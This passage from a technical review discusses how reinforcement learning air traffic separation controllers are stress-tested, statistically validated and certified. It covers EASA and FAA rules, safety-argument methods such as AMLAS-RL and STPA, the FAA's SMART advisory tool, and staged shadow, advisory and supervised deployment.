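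The tester's reward mirrors the controller's. The tester receives 1 for a loss of separation and a smaller amount, decreasing with distance, for each step spent between 3 and 10 nautical miles from another aircraft. If the numbers are those of the 2019 controller with the sign reversed, twelve steps of shadowing at just over 3 nautical miles earn as much as a loss. The tester could earn the most by shadowing first and closing in at the end, but it can also score well without ever causing a loss. Lee and colleagues avoid this by counting the miss distance only once, at the end of the run.

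The reward also has no likelihood term, so it doesn't favor an ordinary slowdown over a determined pursuit. Adding one would require a model of how often real aircraft change speed. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests automated driving, instead gives its tester a bonus of 30 only for collisions that meet formal criteria for a valid failure. Such a rule excludes absurd driving but doesn't rank the remaining failures by likelihood.

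### Searching over the airspace settings

The second set of tests leaves every aircraft under the controller and changes the aircraft's minimum speed, or both the minimum and the maximum. Guo and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation for this. It fits a curve with an error band to the failures counted so far, then tries the setting x at which

μ(x) + kσ(x)

is highest, where μ is the predicted number of failures, σ the uncertainty and k a constant. A setting can get a trial because it looks bad for the controller or because the search knows little about it.

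A third set combines the two methods. Bayesian optimisation picks the minimum speed and the number of aircraft for the tester before each test, and a PPO network then flies the aircraft.

| What the search could change | Worst average found, guided | Worst average found, random |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Minimum and maximum speed | 5.40 | 2.60 |
| Minimum speed, plus the number and actions of the tester's aircraft | 7.00 | 4.80 |

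All six averages are multiples of 0.2, which would be consistent with about ten episodes per setting. The highest of many such noisy averages probably overstates the true figure in both the guided and the random search.

Some of these failures may not reveal a flaw in the controller. It can only change speeds, and with the normal range of 156 to 346 knots, one aircraft can gain 3 nautical miles on another in about a minute. The search could narrow that range to between 280 and 300 knots, where the same gain takes nine minutes and perhaps no policy could have kept the aircraft apart. Similarly, the combined search can raise its failure count by choosing five aircraft for the tester instead of one. Running each failure through a simple planner with full knowledge of the traffic would show whether any set of speeds could have prevented it.

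### A vote among perturbed copies

The same group had already built a module meant to make a trained controller safer in unfamiliar sectors without retraining it. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) attaches it to D2MAV-A. Before each decision, the module makes five copies of the input and adds random noise to each, up to a tenth of each input variable's range. It runs the network five times on each copy, each time with a random fifth of certain units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The spread of the outputs indicates the network's uncertainty. The module draws one action per copy from these outputs and takes a majority vote among the five.

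Guo and colleagues trained D2MAV-A in one simple sector and tested it in three others, with 50 simulations each. The scores are the average number of aircraft, probably out of 30, that got through without losing separation.

| Sector | Controller alone | Noise only | Dropout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 24.60 | 28.60 | 27.21 | 27.60 |
| C | 25.69 | 29.93 | 30.00 | 29.81 |
| D | 23.48 | 25.40 | 26.20 | 25.05 |

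With the full module, 56% fewer aircraft lost separation in sector B, 96% fewer in C and 24% fewer in D. The module helped most in dense traffic and much less in light traffic. In sector C, for example, the score rose from 18.80 to 29.20 when aircraft arrived about every three minutes.

These are large gains for such a simple method, but combining the two halves of the module doesn't increase them. In every sector, at least one half alone beat the full module, and in C and D both did. The full module needs 25 passes through the network per decision, while either half needs five. The paper gives no running times, but 25 passes through a network of this size should fit within the 12 seconds between decisions. However, they seem to work no better than five.

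The randomness itself may explain this result. Drawing one action at random from five dropout runs gives the same probabilities as running the network once with dropout. If the module works as described, 20 of the 25 passes are therefore unnecessary, and the module never uses the spread that was supposed to measure uncertainty. The noise is also much larger than any plausible sensor error, reaching 10 nautical miles for an input that ranges over 100.

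The module always chooses an action, no matter how divided the vote is. A 2–2–1 split among slowing down, holding and speeding up would be a good reason to alert a human controller. Brittain and Wei once proposed alerting the controller to conflicts that speed changes can't solve. An alert based on split votes would still miss cases in which all the copies agree on the wrong action.

Better training traffic probably helps more than the module does. Sector B comes from the original D2MAV-A study, in which controllers trained for their own sectors got at least 29.99 of 30 aircraft through. The controller trained elsewhere got 27.60 through with the module.

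### From a failure to a fix

Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presents the module and the stress tests as parts of one programme. The stress-testing paper suggests that the failures it found could help developers revise the controller, but it reports no retraining. The link from tests to changes is better documented for ACAS X, though its developers didn't try to remove every failure. Making the system intervene earlier against sudden manoeuvres, for example, would have made it alert more often in normal traffic.

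The right fix depends on the failure. ACAS X alerts late because of how its designers penalise alerts, so those penalties are what to revisit. Failures involving silent aircraft call for different training traffic. DD-MARL's reward already penalises those losses of separation in full, but if every aircraft in training runs the same network, the controller never encounters an uncooperative one. Contradictory corrections in a group of three aircraft come from a fault in the coordination rule or the filter, which a larger penalty wouldn't fix.

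Adding a controller's failures to its training can make it too cautious, as can very dense training traffic. Suppose a type of encounter occurs once in 10,000 real flights but in one of every ten training episodes. When the policy can't recognise the encounter in advance, training gives losses from that encounter about 1,000 times too much weight relative to delay.

The repaired controller also needs a new test, because it may pass the old failures only by having memorised them. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains a drone policy on artificial errors in its observations, then sensibly tests it against a different attack, false satellite-navigation signals. The policy earned more reward than the alternatives at every traffic density. Katz and colleagues point out that rerunning the validation after every change to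 a system like ACAS X takes substantial resources.

### When the search finds nothing

A test that finds no failures may just be a weak test. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches on ACAS X, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether no NMAC was possible or the search had missed it. Plain random simulation with the same computing time would have found no NMACs, though at least 18 existed. Guo and colleagues' tester with five aircraft would have looked thorough enough if nobody had run the other testers.

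Failures are also harder to find in good controllers. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that an almost flawless agent may earn the same reward in every successful run, so the reward can't guide a tester toward failures. It proposes starting the search from the settings that look hardest. For separation controllers, testers can at least use miss distance as a guide, but reducing it doesn't always bring the search closer to a failure.

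Even a perfect search for the most likely failure would not determine the total probability of failure. If the most likely path to failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million equally likely paths could still add up to one in a thousand.

A stress test also can't find failures that depend on events it isn't allowed to simulate. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the simulated pilots always followed the collision avoidance advisories eventually, so the search could not have produced the Überlingen collision, in which one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS.

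## Approval for operational use: how much evidence and under which rules

A stress test can uncover ways in which a controller fails, but an authority that has to approve the controller also needs an upper limit on how often it fails. The plainest way to get one is to simulate ordinary traffic and count failures. If the controller fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of N independent episodes without a failure is

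(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

If each episode independently has probability p of a failure, the chance of seeing no failures in N episodes falls to 5% when pN is about 3. N episodes without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/N with 95% confidence.

| Test result | 95% upper limit on the share of episodes with a loss of separation |
|---|---|
| No loss in 25 episodes | 11% |
| No loss in 100 episodes | 3% |
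| One loss in 100 episodes | 4.7% |
| No loss in 10,000 episodes | 0.03% |

The first row is the result for Choi and colleagues' small drones, and the third is for the action-stacking agent from NATS and the Turing Institute. These limits are one-sided, like 3/N. The two-sided interval that many papers report would have an upper limit of 5.4% for one loss in 100 episodes, so the action-stacking agent's true rate of losing separation could be about one episode in 20.

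### From episodes to a target level of safety

ICAO's usual target level of safety for collision risk is 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour in each dimension (along the track, across it and vertically). Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take 3/(5 × 10⁻⁹), or 600 million, flight hours without a fatal accident. EUROCONTROL's ESARR 4, an older European safety requirement, allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, which would take about 194 million accident-free hours to show.

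Computers could simulate 600 million flight hours. A half-hour exercise with ten aircraft in the sector contains five flight hours, so the test needs 120 million exercises. BluebirdDT runs each exercise in 36 seconds, so all of them would take 137 years on one machine, or about seven weeks on a thousand.

But the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. Suppose that once in ten million flight hours, a pilot acts on an instruction meant for another aircraft and causes a collision. Those collisions alone would occur at 20 times ICAO's target rate, but a simulator that leaves out such mistakes would never produce them.

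The 3/N rule also assumes that nobody chose the controller because it passed. A policy that loses separation in 3% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without doing so. If developers train and test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is over 60%. They need to test the policy they choose again, on traffic they didn't use to select it.

### Fewer simulations, more assumptions

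Most simulated flights are uneventful. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic and corrects for this afterwards. If situation x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ p(x)/q(x),

where the sum runs over the simulations that ended in failure.

In the simplest case, the tester simulates one kind of situation. Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets an aircraft that has lost radio contact. If 3,000 simulations of such flights produce no loss of separation, the failure rate for these flights is below 0.1%, so they add less than one failure per 10 million flights overall. Supporting the same limit with random traffic would take 30 million simulated flights.

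The saving depends on the figure of one radio failure in 10,000 flights. If failures are ten times as common, the limit is ten times too low. The other 9,999 flights need separate evidence because the test didn't simulate them.

A test can also underestimate the failure rate, with no sign of this in the results, if the tester wrongly considers some situations harmless and includes too few of them. If these situations are 100 times rarer in the test than in real traffic, each failure in them should count 100 times, but the test will probably contain no such failures.

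The encounter models used for ACAS X describe how aircraft meet when human controllers manage the traffic. A learned separation controller would arrange the traffic differently and so create different encounters, as the overcautious drones did when their detours brought them near more aircraft. Testers would therefore have to simulate the learned controller to estimate how often each kind of encounter would occur.

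Credit for other layers of protection can also reduce the amount of testing required. If one loss of separation in 1,000 leads to a collision, ICAO's target allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ losses per flight hour, and a test with no losses needs only 600,000 hours. But the ratio has to come from the learned controller's own losses, which may be more severe than those under human control. In Diffusion-AC's dense test, more than two in five flights that lost separation also had an NMAC.

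The onboard collision avoidance system can't provide this credit because ICAO excludes it from the calculation, but a human supervisor might. If the supervisor catches 99 of every 100 dangerous instructions, the controller may issue 100 times as many as it could without supervision, provided the two fail independently. If 5% of the dangerous instructions come from a radar error that also misleads the supervisor, at least 5% get through, and the controller may issue at most 20 times as many.

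Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't let applicants treat a learned component less rigorously just because it is part of a larger system. That policy concerns equipment on aircraft. If EASA took the same view of air traffic control, putting a safety filter around a network would not by itself reduce the evidence required for the network.

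### European rules

EASA has published two main AI documents since late 2025, and only the second covers reinforcement learning. The first, NPA 2025-07, was published in November 2025 and proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. They apply to systems that assist people or team up with them, but cover only supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. Another proposal is meant to carry the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

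Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its replies or the second proposal. So aviation had no binding AI specification at that point, and the one under discussion left out reinforcement learning.

The second document is a proposed new issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. Guidance is not law, but it can matter before any law exists, because EASA has based special conditions for individual applications on earlier issues of the paper, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. Those early applications were limited to networks trained offline by supervised learning and excluded components at the two highest levels of criticality.

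A learned separation controller would also be air traffic equipment, which has its own EU rules. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA has to certify equipment that supports air traffic controllers in separating aircraft, and Regulation 2023/1769 covers the organisations that design and produce it. Certification depends on what the equipment does, so a controller trained by reinforcement learning would need it too. EASA lists both regulations among those concerned in the terms of reference for its AI rulemaking.

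Industry standards often provide the accepted way to comply with such rules. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing one for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In 2025 it was still a draft, and the committee planned to limit the first edition to offline supervised learning. It is unclear whether the committee had published it by late 2026. Even if it had, the planned first edition would give developers of a reinforcement learning controller little direct help.

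### Does the reward count as a requirement?

EASA's definition of "learning assurance", as Bezzecchi and colleagues quote it, suggests treating the reward as part of how developers trained the network rather than as a safety requirement that someone has to verify. Applicants must find and correct errors in the learning process, which includes the reward, so that the finished component satisfies its requirements. A high return is no evidence that a controller meets a requirement such as "no more than one loss of separation in a million flight hours".

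The applicant would still have to find any error in the reward, because it would be an error in the learning process. But EASA prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the frozen network that will be in service, so approval depends mostly on tests of behaviour. If the penalty for a loss of separation is too small, a reviewer could discover this in an afternoon by reading the reward, but a test would reveal it only if the traffic was dense enough for the penalty to affect the network's behaviour.

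Academic proposals don't always assess the reward separately either. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) sorts applications into four levels by criticality and autonomy, with stricter requirements at each higher level, and rates autonomous air traffic control as highly safety-critical. Its framework assesses six areas: the algorithm, the simulated environment, the agent, its actions, the hazards and later updates. The reward appears in the description of training but isn't a separate area. It could be assessed under the algorithm or the hazards, but then a reviewer might not examine it unless something else had gone wrong.

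### The FAA and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority

EASA writes general rules first, while the FAA learns from individual applications. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA prefers existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and starts with low-risk uses. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose networks stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Initial approvals are for learned systems. An ordinary PPO or soft actor-critic policy qualifies as "learned" once training stops, so its training method doesn't rule it out, although this alone doesn't make it acceptable.

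Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how this worked for a small neural network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who remain free to ignore it. Collins chose this function because an error would have only minor consequences. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended use, the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would count and recorded the agreement in an approved "issue paper".

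The FAA's agreement with Collins shows that the agency will consider a neural network before general rules exist. It doesn't settle how the FAA would judge a reward function, because advising on cruising altitude doesn't involve responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Approving a system that controls separation would be a much bigger step, and the process used with Collins is for equipment on aircraft.

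The UK has no established route for approving reinforcement learning in live air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a teaching case about a hypothetical agent that advises a controller in a London sector. It describes CAP2970, the Civil Aviation Authority's document on AI in aviation, as emerging but incomplete guidance. The agent's advice would also have to comply with CAP493, the manual that sets out controllers' responsibilities and separation standards.

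The teaching case warns that a reward could give too little weight to a rare but critical situation. The agent would then be consistently wrong, and explanations of single decisions might not expose the error. One remedy it suggests is to break the reward into its terms and check how changing their weights affects the policy. It also calls for a record of why the designers chose each weight.

### Building a safety argument with AMLAS-RL

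Without a rule to follow, an applicant can still build a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted a method from the University of York for this purpose. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

1. Set the safety requirements for the component.
2. Translate them into requirements for reinforcement learning.
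3. Plan the training, the developers' tests and the independent verification.
4. Design the reward and train the policy.
5. Verify the policy independently.
6. Test it within the whole system.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it, and after a failure, the team returns to an earlier stage. The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the policy, so they can't tune the policy to the final test.

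The team considers the reward as early as stage 2, when it identifies requirements that conflict with the goal so that the engineers know which trade-offs the reward will contain. For Diffusion-AC, this would have meant comparing a limit on losses of separation with a reward that scores an arrival with four losses above a timeout with none. In stage 4, the team records the reward along with the other design choices. Verification then uses measures other than the reward and includes a check for reward hacking, which is unwanted behaviour that scores well.

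Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal. The vehicle gains reward for getting closer, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and loses 10 for hitting an obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
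| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 on any mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements in random trials but failed two when it started near the obstacle. The verifiers' targeted trials found this problem, which neither the reward curve nor the developers' own tests had shown. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3.

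Even the random trials don't demonstrate the required 60% success rate, because with 602 successes in 1,000, the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 57.6%. The requirement for unsafe zones limits every mission to 20 steps in them, but the tests compare that limit with an average. An average of 15.9 could come from a quarter of missions spending 50 steps in unsafe zones and the rest fewer than five. The reward doesn't include the limit either, because it subtracts the same 0.1 for the twenty-first unsafe step as for the first.

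The printed formulas also contain errors. The reward subtracts a cost that the paper defines as negative, so read literally, a collision would earn 10 points. In the formal check, the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so the printed requirements are that the vehicle collides at least 60% of the time and reaches the goal at most 10% of the time. The reported results match the intended requirements, so the errors are almost certainly in the paper and not in the program. But a safety argument consists of documents, so a reviewer who approved the formulas as printed would be approving an incorrect reward and incorrect safety requirements.

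### Starting from unsafe actions

Another approach is STPA, an established method of hazard analysis that begins with the instructions that could cause harm. It studies how a system's controllers interact with the processes they control. STPA is hard to apply to a network that turns observations directly into actions, because the network has no separate parts to examine. RL-STPA therefore divides the task into subtasks by hand and analyses those.

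Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, place this analysis in a seven-step process funded by the US Army. The third step puts the reward and cost functions alongside the safety requirements, before training starts. For each subtask, analysts consider four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to a turn that should keep two aircraft apart, they are:

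- The agent doesn't order the turn.
- It orders the turn in the wrong situation, for example toward a third aircraft.
- It orders the turn too early or too late.
- It ends the turn too soon and sends the aircraft back into conflict.

A designer can check a reward function against this list. Using the third item, for example, they can see without running a simulation that penalising only losses of separation is a weakness.

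Senczyszyn and colleagues then disturb the simulation to find out which hazards occur. In their drone example, the success rate fell from 100% in normal conditions to 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95%, which is still far below what air traffic control needs. They also list a better reward and operating limits as countermeasures. They don't report the number of trials, so it's hard to judge how precise the figures are.

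### SMART: advice on traffic flow

In the US, the FAA has put an AI tool into service with far less responsibility than a separation controller would have. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), started around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

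SMART belongs to ICAO's strategic layer. FAA staff review its suggestions, and managers at each facility can decline them. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, the FAA said the tool can't replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Controllers still keep aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* says the tool's purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

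In *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, Davis describes SMART's technique as predictive AI and machine learning. This doesn't establish whether any part of SMART uses reinforcement learning, so SMART's record can't be used as evidence for or against learned controllers.

The launch still drew criticism from Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes Reagan National Airport. He objected to the use of his constituents as "guinea pigs", KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* reports. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, replied that the tool doesn't automate air traffic control and that a human makes every decision. A later conversation with the FAA's administrator eased some of Beyer's worries, according to Graham (2026) in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

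The controllers' union said it had taken no part in the AI tool's design, testing or implementation. WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) also quotes Dave Riley, a retired controller, who isn't worried about the tool going rogue but doubts it will do much about the shortage of controllers.

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers called on the FAA to suspend the rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for expanding nationwide. The FAA instead announced on 10 November that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Davis reports that officials said phased testing,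 training and assessments came before the expansion.

The announcement came 50 days after the launch, so the 90-day evaluation wasn't over if it began at the launch. The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by then, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, which may be enough to suggest that the advice saves time but is unlikely to reveal a rare side effect, such as reroutes that together overload a neighbouring sector.

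The lawmakers' questions seem reasonable even for a tool with so little authority. But the human controllers limit the harm a bad suggestion can do, so SMART needs much less evidence than a system that issues instructions to aircraft.

### Shadow operation

A learned separation controller could also take on responsibility gradually. In shadow operation, it receives live data but nobody acts on its instructions. This is safe and works well for exposing data problems, such as late radar reports or outdated flight plans.

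A shadow-mode trial, in which the agent proposes instructions but a human controller directs the traffic, can't directly measure how well the agent keeps aircraft apart. Suppose the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right. The real traffic then follows the controller's choice, and what would have happened after the left turn is unknown. Comparing the two instructions isn't enough, since both may be safe. Researchers can simulate the rest of the agent's plan, but then the evidence depends on the simulator.

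### Advisory use

Next, the agent could recommend instructions to a controller, who decides whether to issue them. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) places AI that supports human decisions at Level 1 of its scale. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention.

At this stage, researchers can measure how often controllers reject the advice, and why. A low rejection rate is only weak evidence of safety because, according to the teaching case, a person who mostly monitors a system gradually loses track of the traffic, and may then accept a bad recommendation. Researchers could test for this by inserting deliberately poor recommendations in a simulator and counting how many the controllers catch.

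When an agent only advises a controller, the controller may wait half a minute before acting on the advice or do something else, whereas the training simulator carries out every instruction immediately. If the agent plans seven small turns in a row, only the first two may be carried out. Training should therefore include delayed and rejected advice, or the agent will face situations in service that it has never met.

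The teaching case suggests showing controllers the critic's estimate of future reward as a sign of confidence, but cautions that a low estimate doesn't mean the agent will fail. A more basic problem is that, with a summed reward, the estimate mixes safety with delay and route keeping, so it can drop because a flight will be late or stay high because a bonus is near. A separate estimate of the probability of losing separation would be more useful, though someone would have to check it against actual outcomes.

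### Supervised control

Under supervised control, the agent issues instructions itself and a person can override it. EASA cautions that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, if the agent usually turns one of two converging aircraft away a minute before they would lose separation, the supervisor can't tell until then whether it will act. If it doesn't, the supervisor has less than a minute to notice, choose a turn, radio the pilot and wait for the aircraft to respond. An agent that ensures separation early gives the supervisor several minutes. The supervisor's value as a layer of protection therefore depends partly on how early the reward trains the agent to act.

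Evidence from real traffic also accumulates slowly. A sector with ten aircraft for 16 hours a day produces about 58,000 flight hours a year. Demonstrating the earlier limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ losses per flight hour required 600,000 clean hours, which would take one sector about ten years. Ten sectors could do it in about one year, if their traffic is similar enough to combine.

All those hours would have to come from the same policy. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos point out that retraining can change the whole network, so they would require recertification for safety-critical uses. If developers retrain every six months, the ten sectors never accumulate more than half the hours they need. Changing one weight in the reward has the same effect, because the next training run produces a different policy.
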